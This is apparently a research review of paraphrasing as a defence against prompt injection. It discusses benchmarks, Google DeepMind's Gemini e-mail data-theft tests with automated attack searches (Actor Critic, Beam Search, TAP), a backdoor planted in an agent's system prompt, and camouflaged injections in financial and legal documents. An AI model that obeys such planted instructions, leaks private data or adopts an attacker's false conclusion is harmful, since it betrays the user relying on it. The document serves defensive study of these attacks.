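Paraphrasing looked better in the first large test on injections. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 seven ordinary language tasks, such as spotting spam or summarising a news item, and planted a different task or a rival input in the data. Their strongest attack surrounded the planted task with line breaks, a false statement that the original task was finished and an order to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-4 also did the paraphrasing, which was meant to break up this arrangement.

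The main score was accuracy on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. Its average over the seven legitimate tasks fell from 0.75 without a defence to 0.21 with paraphrasing, the lowest of the five preventive defences in the study. The next lowest was 0.38, with a warning to ignore instructions in the data. The model tested is long out of date, and the attacker did not try to adapt.

These results weaken the argument that a plain instruction survives rewording. An attack with none of the surrounding tricks scored 0.62 undefended, so the score should have stayed near that if paraphrasing had removed only the tricks. GPT-4 must often have damaged the planted task itself, though Liu and colleagues don't say how. It may have turned the order into part of a description, changed the data that the attacker's task needed, or even carried out the order instead of rewording it. The argument still holds when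 the paraphraser preserves the meaning of the text, which it doesn't always do.

The same unfaithfulness damaged legitimate work. With no attack present, paraphrasing lowered average performance on the seven tasks by 0.14, more than any of the other preventive defences. The losses were very uneven:

| Legitimate task | No defence | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | 0.48 | 0.01 |
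| Hate-speech detection | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Summarisation | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Spam detection | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Grammar correction is close to a worst case, since a paraphraser is likely to remove the mistakes that the target model is supposed to correct. Without grammar correction, the average loss falls to about 0.09. Of the two tasks not shown, natural-language inference lost 0.06 and duplicate-sentence detection gained 0.04.

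Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing on tool-using agents in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. They paraphrased the user's query and not the tools' responses, so their paraphrasing figures are for direct injection, where the attacker's instruction is in the user's prompt. With paraphrasing, average attack success across 13 models fell from 78.38% to 56.87%. The success rate fell for 12 models but rose for GPT-4o, from 55.50% to 62.50%. Before the defence, GPT-4o had refused more of the direct injections than any other model, so the rewording may have made some instructions look less suspicious, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

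They say the defence is weak because the attacker's intent survives the rewording and the agent acts on it. Results from their other rewriting defence fit this explanation. Its instructions were to make the query secure and relevant to the task, even if that changed the meaning, and average attack success fell further, to 44.45%. It did better than plain paraphrasing on every model except Llama 3 70B. *INFUSE* (2026), a recent benchmark of injections against agents, similarly uses a paraphraser instructed to rewrite outside text as neutral, factual information. Unlike a request for a faithful paraphrase, that instruction implies that orders should be removed.

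Zhang and colleagues also tested a backdoor planted as example plans in the agent's system prompt. The examples taught the agent to use the attacker's tool whenever a rare, ornate phrase appeared in a request. Paraphrasing reduced the attack's average success only from 42.12% to 29.06%, and on GPT-4o from 100% to 84.75%, whereas it had nearly eliminated word triggers in the classifier tests of *Text Laundering*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised the reworded phrase by its meaning. If so, a capable model can make an attack less dependent on wording than its designer intended.

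Average utility fell only slightly, from 29.46% of tasks completed to 27.69%. But seven of the 13 models completed fewer than 11% of the tasks even without a defence, so their scores could not fall much. Among the more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost unaffected, while GPT-4o-mini dropped from 50% to 36.5%.

### How much the adaptive result proves

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access to the agent's parameters, the defence and the full prompts. They also optimised a separate string for each test case, knowing the user's request. Most real attackers would need one string that works across many requests.

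Using the agent's own model as the paraphraser also helped the attacker, who needed only one set of parameters to attack both steps. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may also be unusually easy to steer into copying a string. A stronger, separate paraphraser with secret parameters would block this form of the attack, though perhaps not simpler ones. In Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment, a plain request often got ChatGPT to copy a suffix unchanged.

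Zhan and colleagues did not measure utility, so they say their figures cannot show which defence is best. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that a defence has to do well both against adaptive attacks and on ordinary work. They found that existing defences did worse on these tests than earlier studies had reported. Without a utility test, an attack's success rate can be misleading, as an incident in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) shows. When its researchers gave GPT-4o the paraphrasing prompt recommended by Liu and colleagues, it kept returning a sentence about the date of its training data, and they had to write a new prompt to get any paraphrases. A defence that failed in this way would stop nearly every injection without paraphrasing anything.

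Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence only on its own, leaving combinations to future work. A perplexity filter in front of a paraphraser, for instance, would force the attacker to find strings that read naturally and still work after rewording.

Later research has weakened the need for white-box access more than any other limitation. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to revise injections over several rounds, with only limited feedback from the target agent. With no defence, it succeeded in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier black-box attack given the same number of tries. Against the defence DataFilter, the rates were 33.4% and 5.7%. Another defence, Progent, held AutoDojo to 7.7%. None of these figures is for a paraphraser, but they show that an attacker can adapt without access to a model's parameters.

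Newer models resist attacks better, particularly when the attacker wants an action rather than a false answer. Chen and colleagues, whose attacker had up to 64 tries, report results for the two goals separately. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer in 40.57% of cases but made the attacker's change to an application in only 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The other five agents made the change in 59% to 91% of cases. The rates for changes are more closely comparable with Zhan and colleagues' results, because all of InjecAgent's attacks require the agent to use a tool.

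## Gemini as an e-mail assistant

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of paraphrasing as a defence for Gemini, the model behind the assistant in Gmail and Google's other office software. The attackers in these tests could only send text to the assistant and observe its response. This is closer to what an outsider could do than the attack tested by Zhan and colleagues, who gave their attacker the parameters of small open models. On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing almost eliminated two of the three kinds of attack. On Gemini 2.0, the most successful of the attacks adapted to the paraphraser worked 95.2% of the time.

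### A theft by e-mail

The assistant in these tests can read and send e-mail. Each test starts with an invented conversation in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport or social security number. As Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains, the conversation ends with the user asking for a summary of their latest e-mail, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the e-mail. With the paraphrase defence on, a model rewords the e-mail before the assistant reads it but leaves the user's messages unchanged.

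The attacker doesn't know what the user has said, so must ask in the e-mail for whatever private information there is. Google considers this harder than getting a model to produce a generic bad answer. The attacker must also include the address where the assistant should send the information, and for the attack to work, the paraphraser must reproduce that address exactly. A faithful paraphraser will do so, because people need the addresses in their ordinary mail.

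Security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair have attacked the real product in the same way, using hidden instructions in an e-mail or calendar invitation sent to the user. When the user later asks a Gemini assistant about their mail or appointments, the instructions can make it switch on an appliance in the user's home or start filming the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. After they reported their findings, Google added defences, and the researchers then estimated that the risk could fall to between very low and medium.

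### Three searches for a working e-mail

Three automated searches produced the hostile e-mails. Each search generates a text, tests it on the assistant and uses the response to improve the text.

Actor Critic uses a second language model, controlled by the attacker, to write the e-mail. The system under attack returns the probability that the attack will succeed, and the attacker's model uses this score to revise the e-mail. This repeats until the attack succeeds, and the resulting e-mail is in natural language.

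Beam Search starts with a plain request to send the private information to the attacker. If the assistant doesn't comply, the search adds random tokens to the end and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens if the probability has gone up and otherwise removes them. The finished e-mail is a readable request followed by random tokens. It resembles the GCG prompts of 2023, but Beam Search doesn't need the model's gradient.

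Anay Mehrotra and colleagues designed Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in 2024 for jailbreaks. An attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, the search discards the weak ones, and the model develops the rest. Google adapted TAP to data theft. Like Actor Critic, it produces natural language, but it uses only the assistant's text, without probabilities.

An attacker who can see probabilities can measure progress long before an attack works. If a change of wording raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, this attacker can see the improvement and keep the change. An attacker who sees only the replies will almost certainly see a failure both times. But TAP needs only the replies, which anyone with an account can see, so it requires the least access of the three.

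### Gemini 1.5: two searches fail and one survives

The first tests used static attacks. The table gives the attack success rates on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, with and without the defence, and the rates that remained on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Search | Flash, no defence | Flash, paraphrased | Pro, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6% | 1% | 0% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
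| TAP | 82.4% | 40% | 36.4% |

In Shi and colleagues' tables, TAP e-mails still worked in more than a third of conversations on both models after paraphrasing, which contradicts their statement that it brought success "close to zero across all attacks". An attacker who had tried all three searches would send the TAP e-mail, so paraphrasing reduced the attacker's best success rate on Flash from 97.6% to 40%. That is a large improvement, but nobody should trust the assistant with sensitive information such as a passport number.

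The Beam Search result is consistent with the 2023 experiments, since paraphrasing removes the noise and leaves mostly the plain request. Gemini 1.5 evidently resisted that request well, whereas Vicuna-7B often obeyed plain instructions in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Paraphrasing is therefore a good defence against this kind of attack only if the target model already ignores the plain request.

The Actor Critic result is more surprising because its e-mails were in natural language, like TAP's, and were the most successful of all without a defence, yet almost none worked after paraphrasing. So an attack can read well and still depend on its exact wording. The difference may come from the feedback each method uses. A search guided by probabilities can accumulate many small advantages of phrasing, each too slight to change a reply by itself, and a paraphrase would undo most of them. TAP's feedback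 reflects only changes big enough to affect what the assistant writes, which should push it towards better pretexts, and paraphrasing preserves those. The figures fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

### Gemini 2.0: adapting to the paraphraser

For Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. The defence was on in both columns of this table.

| Search | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
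|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Even the static attacks were far more successful than on Gemini 1.5. Actor Critic's success rate rose from 1% or less to 53.0%, and TAP's roughly doubled. The e-mails may have differed as well as the model, so these figures don't establish whether Gemini 2.0 was more likely to follow a reworded instruction or whether the searches had found instructions that were more likely to work after rewording. In either case, the near-zero results on the older model were poor predictors of results on the newer one.

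An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can run all three searches in advance and send only the e-mail that works best. For this attacker, adapting to the paraphraser raised the success rate from 77.4% to 95.2%. The adaptive column doesn't show this increase when averaged over the three searches, because the average gives equal weight to searches the attacker would discard. By that measure, success fell from 49.3% with static attacks to 43.7% with adaptive ones.

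Actor Critic and Beam Search succeeded less often against the paraphraser as adaptive attacks than as static ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can still send the static e-mail, so the best adaptive e-mail must succeed at least 53.0% of the time for Actor Critic and at least 17.6% for Beam Search. The two adaptive searches therefore failed to find e-mails as good as ones that already existed.

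Randomness in the paraphraser probably made it harder for Beam Search to find useful tokens. For example, some extra tokens might raise an e-mail's average chance of success from 2% to 4%, while different paraphrases of the same e-mail have chances anywhere between 0% and 20%. One measurement would then give almost no information about whether the tokens helped, and Beam Search would often keep useless tokens and discard good ones. It could average over several paraphrases of each e-mail, but halving the noise takes four times as many paraphrases. TAP faces the same randomness, but it rewrites the whole e-mail, and a new pretext may change the result enough to be detectable despite the noise.

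Both columns include the paraphraser, so they don't show directly how much it reduced the attacker's best success rate. But adaptive TAP still succeeded 95.2% of the time, so in this scenario paraphrasing can't have reduced a capable attacker's success rate by more than 4.8 percentage points.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) names two other defences that weakened in the same way, working well against static attacks but much less well against adaptive ones. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and self-reflection has a model check for signs of an attack. Google DeepMind concludes that a defence tested only on static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

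### Summaries, lost details and waiting time

Paraphrasing did little harm to the assistant's ordinary work in these tests. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, summaries scored 0.287 for quality with the defence and 0.305 without it. Liu and colleagues had found a much larger loss for summarisation with GPT-4, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the paraphraser and the texts.

Summarising is also an easy test, because a good summary leaves out most of the original wording anyway. Other requests depend on the exact wording, such as copying a booking reference into a form, quoting a clause from a contract or working out whether a landlord's tone has changed. If the paraphraser drops or alters the relevant detail, the assistant cannot recover it and may not detect the error. Telling the paraphraser to copy all names, numbers and addresses exactly would help, but it would also guarantee that the attacker's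 address gets through.

Paraphrasing also delays the reply, because the assistant reads the paraphrase and can't start until an extra model call has produced it. A classifier that only decides whether an e-mail is hostile can run at the same time as the assistant, as long as the system holds back the reply and any tool calls until the classifier is done. If the assistant needs four seconds and either defence needs three, the user waits seven seconds with the paraphraser and four with the classifier.

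The wait also grows with the length of the text, since the paraphraser has to rewrite all of it. Wang and colleagues measured a small delay when paraphrasing prompts, which are usually much shorter than an e-mail thread. An agent that opens one page after another has to wait each time. An e-mail provider could avoid most of the delay by paraphrasing messages when they arrive, but it would then process a lot of mail that no user will ever ask about. Paraphrasing in advance wouldn't work for a web page the agent has only just found.

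### Training Gemini to ignore the instructions

In addition to changing the text that Gemini 2.5 reads, Google DeepMind changed the model through adversarial training, which it also calls model hardening. It used its automated attacks to generate effective injections aimed at sensitive information and put them into a large set of realistic scenarios. It then fine-tuned Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. In the e-mail test, that would mean giving the summary and sending nothing.

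The attack success rate fell, and Google DeepMind reports no significant effect on normal tasks. It also warns that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers may still find new weaknesses. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Adversarial training tries to lower $s$, the undefended chance of success for each text, whereas a paraphraser changes the text and leaves $s$ as it is. Because adversarial training tries to lower $s$ even for texts whose meaning is hostile, it is better suited to an attack like TAP's, which a faithful paraphrase leaves largely intact. It also preserves every detail of the e-mail and adds no call while the user is waiting. Its main drawback is that it requires access to the model's training, so a company that builds an agent on somebody else's closed model usually can't use it, but anybody can add a paraphraser.

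Training and paraphrasing can in principle work together, because training that lowers $s$ for the reworded texts also lowers the success rate with the paraphraser in place. Google DeepMind recommends combining hardening with other layers of defence. The layers it names are input and output checks, such as classifiers, and safeguards in the surrounding system.

### The defences Google lists for its products

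Google's later accounts of its products don't mention paraphrasing. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published about a month after the tests, lists five additions to the hardened model:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in e-mails and files
- reminders around the content that tell the model to stick to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links, and a refusal to display external images
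- a request for the user's confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events
- notices telling users that Gemini has stopped an attack.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes similar defences the following April. They include fixed rules, such as limits on which tools the assistant may use in sequence, along with trained detectors, defences based on language models and further hardening. Paraphrasing is again missing from the list. This doesn't prove that Google rejected it, since the company may not publish every safeguard it uses. But Google's researchers had tested paraphrasing, and the company would probably have included it in at least one of two fairly detailed lists if it were a major part of its defences.

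Google tells administrators that when Gemini finds a malicious prompt in one of several e-mails, it leaves that e-mail out of the summary instead of rewording it, and shows the user a notice that some content was excluded. If every message looks suspicious, Gemini blocks the request. When the detector wrongly flags a legitimate e-mail, the user can lose the whole message from the summary. But the user knows from the notice that something is missing and can open the message, whereas they wouldn't know if a paraphraser had silently changed a detail. Failing to detect a malicious e-mail is worse, because the e-mail then reaches the model in the attacker's own words.

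Google has also changed how it tests its defences. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks from human testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports. A model generates variants of each attack, and Google runs them against applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence. Because the other defences stay in place, the difference shows what that defence adds to the system people use. A paraphraser that mainly stopped noisy suffixes might add very little if the hardened model already ignored them. But the variants start from known attacks, so the result still depends on whether the searches that supply the catalogue have had a chance to adapt to the defence.

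## Malicious instructions written as professional prose

An assistant that reads financial reports or contracts can do harm without calling a tool. If an attacker gets it to describe a risky fund as safe, the user may act on the advice. Aaditya Pai of Columbia University tested paraphrasing against this kind of attack in two papers, with different results. Paraphrasing cut attack success by more than half on all three models in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026), which used synthetic documents. In *PARSE* (Pai, 2026), which used excerpts from real documents, 31 of 122 attacks succeeded with no defence and 30 succeeded with paraphrasing.

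### A conclusion planted in the document

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) had introduced the attack a little earlier, calling it domain-camouflaged injection. An ordinary injection is recognisable because it tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. A camouflaged one reads like a remark by an analyst or a lawyer, giving plausible reasoning and then the conclusion the attacker wants. A language model reads the document and writes the injection in the same vocabulary and tone, avoiding anything that sounds like a command. In Pai's threat model, the attacker knows the field but not the exact document, so this method gives the attacker more information than the threat model allows.

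In one test, the agent had to rate a fund's investment risk as high, medium or low. The document supported a rating of medium-high. The attacker wrote a passage calling that rating overly conservative and putting the true risk at low. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no defence, answered "low" and repeated the attacker's reasoning. When given a paraphrase instead, it answered "medium-high" and cited the fund's concentrated positions and unhedged geopolitical risks.

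Detectors often miss malicious instructions camouflaged as professional prose. Pai gave Llama 3.1 8B a few examples of ordinary injections and asked it to spot others. It caught 93.8% of ordinary injections but only 9.7% of camouflaged ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 100% of ordinary injections and 55.6% of camouflaged ones. A paraphraser doesn't have to recognise an attack to disrupt it, so it might work where a detector fails.

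But the attack relies mostly on meaning, and a faithful paraphrase of the fund document would still say that the rating was too cautious. It is also unclear whether such a sentence is an injection. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose that planted content is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a buyer's evidence in a dispute may claim a refund of $1,074.99 when the user has told the agent to go by the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In Pai's original set-up, the agent had a single document and was told to rely on it, so neither the agent nor a paraphraser could tell that one passage came from somebody else.

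### Synthetic documents

The synthetic-document study used 45 tasks, divided equally between finance, law and general subjects, with documents of 200 to 400 words. Each of three agents did every task twice under each defence, with a different camouflaged attack each time. Pai ran the same number of trials with an ordinary injection. The study had 3,510 trials in total, including a smaller test of Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the documents for all three agents and also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

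Two of the other defences leave the document's wording unchanged. Spotlighting marks the document as outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's task after it. Llama Guard 4 blocked any document it classified as unsafe. The table shows how often camouflaged attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
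| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

On Haiku, paraphrasing did slightly better than spotlighting, with four successful attacks in 90 trials against six. On Llama and Gemini, paraphrasing was the only single defence that made a clear difference. Spotlighting had looked much stronger when Microsoft researchers proposed it in 2024. It then cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026). But spotlighting's markers are meant to stop the model from obeying instructions in outside text, and a camouflaged passage may contain no instructions to obey. Using spotlighting and paraphrasing together was not clearly better than paraphrasing alone.

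The reductions from paraphrasing had p-values of 0.039 on Haiku, 0.041 on Llama and 0.0004 on Gemini. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the defence had no effect. Pai compared six defences with no defence on each of three models, and a few of those 18 comparisons are likely to give low p-values by luck. After a standard correction for this, only the Gemini result would remain significant. But success fell on all three models and did not rise in any of the nine combinations of model and subject, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

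Paraphrasing also seemed to improve utility, which rose from 94.4% to 97.2% on Haiku, from 75.0% to 87.2% on Llama and from 72.2% to 78.3% on Gemini. With Llama Guard 4, utility on the same models was 77.8%, 64.4% and 64.4% respectively. Every document in these trials contained an attack, so the figures don't measure how paraphrasing affects clean documents.

Pai's breakdown of the failures makes the improvement less impressive. With no defence, Llama failed 45 of 180 tasks, 39 of them by refusing to answer. With paraphrasing it never refused, but its wrong answers rose from 6 to 22. Gemini's wrong answers rose from 19 to 28, while its uselessly short replies fell from 29 to 11. Some of the new errors may be on tasks that the agents would otherwise have refused or barely answered, but the paraphraser may also have removed facts the agents needed.

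### Real documents

For the second study, Pai collected sections of company filings, US federal rules, abstracts of clinical trials and AI papers, and engineers' reports on software failures, and cut each to 500 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a legitimate task, a malicious goal and a camouflaged attack for each document, but no person checked the tasks or the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only agent tested and also judged its own answers.

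Paraphrasing reduced attack success from 25.4% to 24.6%. It also reduced utility from 91.8% to 82.8%, or from 112 completed tasks to 101. In an example from Pai, a filing stated that sales in one segment had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, and how much of the rise came from acquisitions and how much from growth in the existing business. The paraphrase said only that revenue had grown substantially for both reasons, so an agent asked for the growth rate could no longer calculate it.

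The overall attack success rate hides large differences between fields. Converting Pai's percentages into counts gives these results:

| Field | Tasks | Successes, no defence | Successes, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Software operations (DevOps) | 25 | 6 | 9 |
| Medicine | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| Law | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Science | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 122 | 31 | 30 |

Although the total changed by only one, paraphrasing changed the outcome of many tasks. The increases in DevOps, medicine and law add up to six, so at least six attacks succeeded only on the paraphrase. The decreases in finance and science add up to seven, so at least seven attacks succeeded only on the original document. The real numbers may be higher, because opposite changes within a field cancel out.

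These results don't prove that paraphrasing helps in finance and harms in DevOps. Each task had one run per defence, and with about 25 tasks in a field, a difference of two or three successes could easily be due to chance. For this reason, Pai treats the results by field as exploratory.

### Counting the attacks that changed

The p-values give more information about these changes. Pai used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks with the same outcome in both conditions. It compares the number of attacks that a defence stopped with the number that succeeded only when the defence was on. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this favourable to the defence if each direction were equally likely. The total number of successes in each condition gives the difference between the two counts, and the p-value then usually determines both. It doesn't for paraphrasing, because the p-value is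 0.5 whenever the counts differ by one in the defence's favour. The table gives the counts worked out in this way.

| Defence | Successes | Attacks stopped | New successes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 23 | 12 | 4 | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 23 | 13 | 5 | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 64.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 30 | at least 7 | at least 6 | 82.8% |
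| PARSE | 19 | 19 | 7 | 86.9% |

Four attacks that failed without spotlighting succeeded with it, even though spotlighting leaves every word of the document in place. An attack that succeeds only after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that the rewording strengthened it. Some attacks probably come so close to succeeding that almost any change to the prompt can make them work.

The judge may add some noise. *INFUSE* ran its judge twice on 388 recorded agent runs and got the same verdict 90.2% of the time. A judge that inconsistent would change about 12 verdicts in 122 tasks, nearly as many as the 13 that must have changed under paraphrasing. But the Llama Guard result suggests that Pai's judge was steadier. Llama Guard either blocks a document or passes it on unchanged, and no failed attack became a success. Unless Pai reused the earlier answers for the documents Llama Guard passed,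 the agent and judge gave fairly consistent results on identical text.

The results also depend on chance in how the paraphraser words each document. Pai tested a variant of PARSE, described below, that gave every DevOps document a plain paraphrase. Four attacks succeeded on those 25 documents, compared with nine in the main paraphrasing test. If both tests used the same paraphrasing prompt, then paraphrasing the documents a second time turned an apparent increase, from six successes to nine, into a decrease, from six to four.

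Across all 122 tasks, the margin of error on the change in success is roughly plus or minus six to nine percentage points, depending on how many outcomes changed. Paraphrasing could therefore have a benefit of several points that this test failed to detect, or do some harm. But the test rules out a benefit as large as the one on synthetic documents, where paraphrasing removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks on the same agent.

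It is also unclear how serious the successful attacks were. Across 122 tasks with no defence, the judge counted the user's task as completed in 112 and the attack as successful in 31, so at least 21 tasks received both verdicts. In those cases, the agent may have answered the question correctly and added the attacker's conclusion, which is less damaging than replacing the right risk rating with a wrong one.

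### PARSE, a paraphraser that keeps a list of facts

Pai designed PARSE to neutralise suspicious sentences without losing the facts in the rest. It works as follows:

1. One model call identifies the document's field. Another, known as the gate, scores how much the document tries to direct its reader, from 0 to 1. A document that scores below 0.5 gets a plain paraphrase and skips the remaining steps.
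2. For the other documents, a model labels each sentence as factual, directive or mixed and scores how likely it is to be an injection. It makes allowances for the field, so that "shall" in a regulation doesn't count as suspicious. It also lists the facts in the factual sentences.
3. Claude Sonnet rewrites the document. It heavily rewords sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly rewords those from 0.3 to 0.6, and copies the rest exactly. Every listed fact has to appear in the result.
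4. Another call checks that the facts are there. If any are missing, the rewriter gets one more try.

This takes three to five calls and costs about one cent per document. A retrieval system can do it when it adds the document to its collection.

With PARSE, 19 attacks (15.6%) succeeded, the lowest rate in the study. Utility was 86.9%, about halfway between plain paraphrasing and no defence. The p-value was 0.014, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0071 required after correcting for the seven defences Pai tested, including two variants of PARSE. Llama Guard 4 met the corrected threshold, with a p-value of 0.004, but lowered utility by 27 percentage points. Spotlighting and sandwiching each allowed only four more successful attacks than PARSE, and both are much simpler and had higher utility.

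An early version of Pai's paper called the PARSE result meaningful because the study had enough tasks to detect an effect of that size. The revised version drops this argument. Having enough tasks reduces the risk of missing a real effect, but doesn't correct for having seven chances to find a false one.

The result is harder to interpret because the gate sent 72 of the 122 documents (59%) to plain paraphrasing, which had shown no overall benefit. If those documents fared the same as in the plain paraphrasing test, the other 50 must account for all of PARSE's 11 fewer successes. Pai could not check this because the results of individual trials had not been kept.

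The variant mentioned above, which put all financial, legal and medical documents through the full procedure and paraphrased the rest instead of using the gate, gives some indirect evidence. In those three fields, the number of successful attacks fell only from 19 to 17. In finance it stayed at eight, although plain paraphrasing had reduced it to two and PARSE with its gate to three. Across all five fields, 27 attacks succeeded against the variant, which stopped 17 attacks but allowed 13 new ones. Pai concludes that the gate works better than a rule based on the field. The results are equally consistent with the full procedure having little effect and luck playing a large part in the main test.

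A second variant did the analysis in a single call instead of in separate steps, and 40 attacks (32.8%) succeeded. It stopped nine attacks but let 18 new ones through. Pai takes this as confirmation that the separate steps are necessary. The increase over no defence could be due to chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.06). The gap between 40 successes and PARSE's 19 is less likely to be chance, and suggests that the way a defence rewrites a document strongly affects how many attacks succeed.

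PARSE only partly detected the attackers' sentences. In the 84 documents with surviving records, the attackers' sentences had an average injection score of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for legitimate sentences, but only 42.2% of them reached the 0.6 threshold for heavy rewording.

None of the attackers knew about PARSE. An attacker who did could write a passage with few directive phrases, so that the gate sends the document to plain paraphrasing. A false statement presented as fact might work even better. If the second step adds it to the list of facts, the rewriter has to keep it, and the final check will require it to be there. Pai describes both weaknesses but did not test them.

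### Why the two studies disagree

Pai's explanation is that real documents are longer and denser than synthetic ones, and mix facts with authoritative language. Length can't account for much, since the real excerpts had at most 500 words and the synthetic documents had 200 to 400. The mixture of facts and authoritative language better explains the loss of utility, as the sales example shows. It explains the attack results less well, because company filings have plenty of both, yet paraphrasing worked best in finance.

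The synthetic-document and real-document studies agree about finance. On Haiku, paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 8 to 2 in 30 trials with synthetic financial documents, and from 8 to 2 in 24 trials with real ones. The disagreement comes from the other fields. On real documents outside finance, successful attacks rose from 23 to 28, but three of those four fields were not in the synthetic study. The fourth, law, was in both, and successful attacks fell from 4 to 1 on synthetic documents but rose from 6 to 7 on real ones. These numbers are too small to show that paraphrasing has a different effect on real legal documents.

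The attacks may matter more than the documents. With no defence, they succeeded on Haiku in 25.4% of the real-document tasks and 14.4% of the synthetic ones, so the newer attacks may have been better. Pai's results also vary with the set-up, even when the tasks and the model stay the same. In the original attack paper, camouflaged attacks on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 65.9% of the time. In the synthetic-document study, which reused the 45 tasks, the rate was 21.1%. On Llama, the rate rose from 11.8% to 22.2%. The change on Gemini is larger than the effect of any defence that Pai tested on camouflaged attacks.

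The way an attack supports its conclusion could also explain some of the difference. Pai thinks camouflaged attacks depend on authoritative, directive phrasing, which paraphrasing removes. This would apply to a bare recommendation to sell a share, since a neutral rewrite can turn it into one opinion among several. A false statement about why a server failed has no such phrasing to remove. If the attacks on DevOps and medical documents contained more statements like this, paraphrasing would have had less effect on them, but Pai did not sort the attacks this way.

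For each case, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote several attacks that had the same harmful aim and differed only in how they justified it. They tested these against a defence that finds and removes injections instead of rewording them. With the defence on, attacks that directly stated what the agent should do succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for attacks that misinterpreted a value the agent could see and 12.1% for attacks that made false claims about the current situation. A defence that stops an attack stated as a goal can therefore miss the same attack stated as a fact.

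Planted claims can also survive large changes of wording. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, false claims aimed at purchasing agents succeeded in 81.1% of trials across ten languages, close to the 80.6% in English, though only 44.4% succeeded in Russian. The researchers attribute this vulnerability to how a model was trained to treat such claims, because one model resisted the paraphrased versions. However, Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. A reviewer can check the code itself, but the paraphrase an agent reads may omit the figures that would expose a false claim.

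A paraphraser that drops details could produce both of Pai's results. On the fund document, a faithful rewording would have kept the attacker's opinion that the risk was low, so the paraphraser probably left it out or weakened it. In the sales example, it left out the figures. Whether the defence helps would then depend on which details the paraphraser drops, and could vary with the field, the prompt and the run.

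### Evidence from other researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated either study. The closest test is in *INFUSE*, where agents work through a command line and the attacks tell them to take actions such as installing a malicious package or changing file permissions. *INFUSE* tested defences on tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked. With no defence, the attack success rate averaged 58.2% across five models. Paraphrasing by each agent's own model lowered that average by 16.3 points, but the rate rose by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B.

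Putting labelled markers around outside text, a technique closely related to spotlighting, lowered the average by 32.5 points and helped on all five models. Repeated reminders to follow only the user's task lowered it by 43.9 points. That ranking matches Pai's results on real documents, where spotlighting and sandwiching both outperformed paraphrasing. However, these attacks were explicit orders, which markers and reminders are designed to counter, and some of the defences ran on fewer tasks than others. The test supports Pai's warning against relying on paraphrasing alone, but it doesn't show which defence is best against a false conclusion in a financial report.

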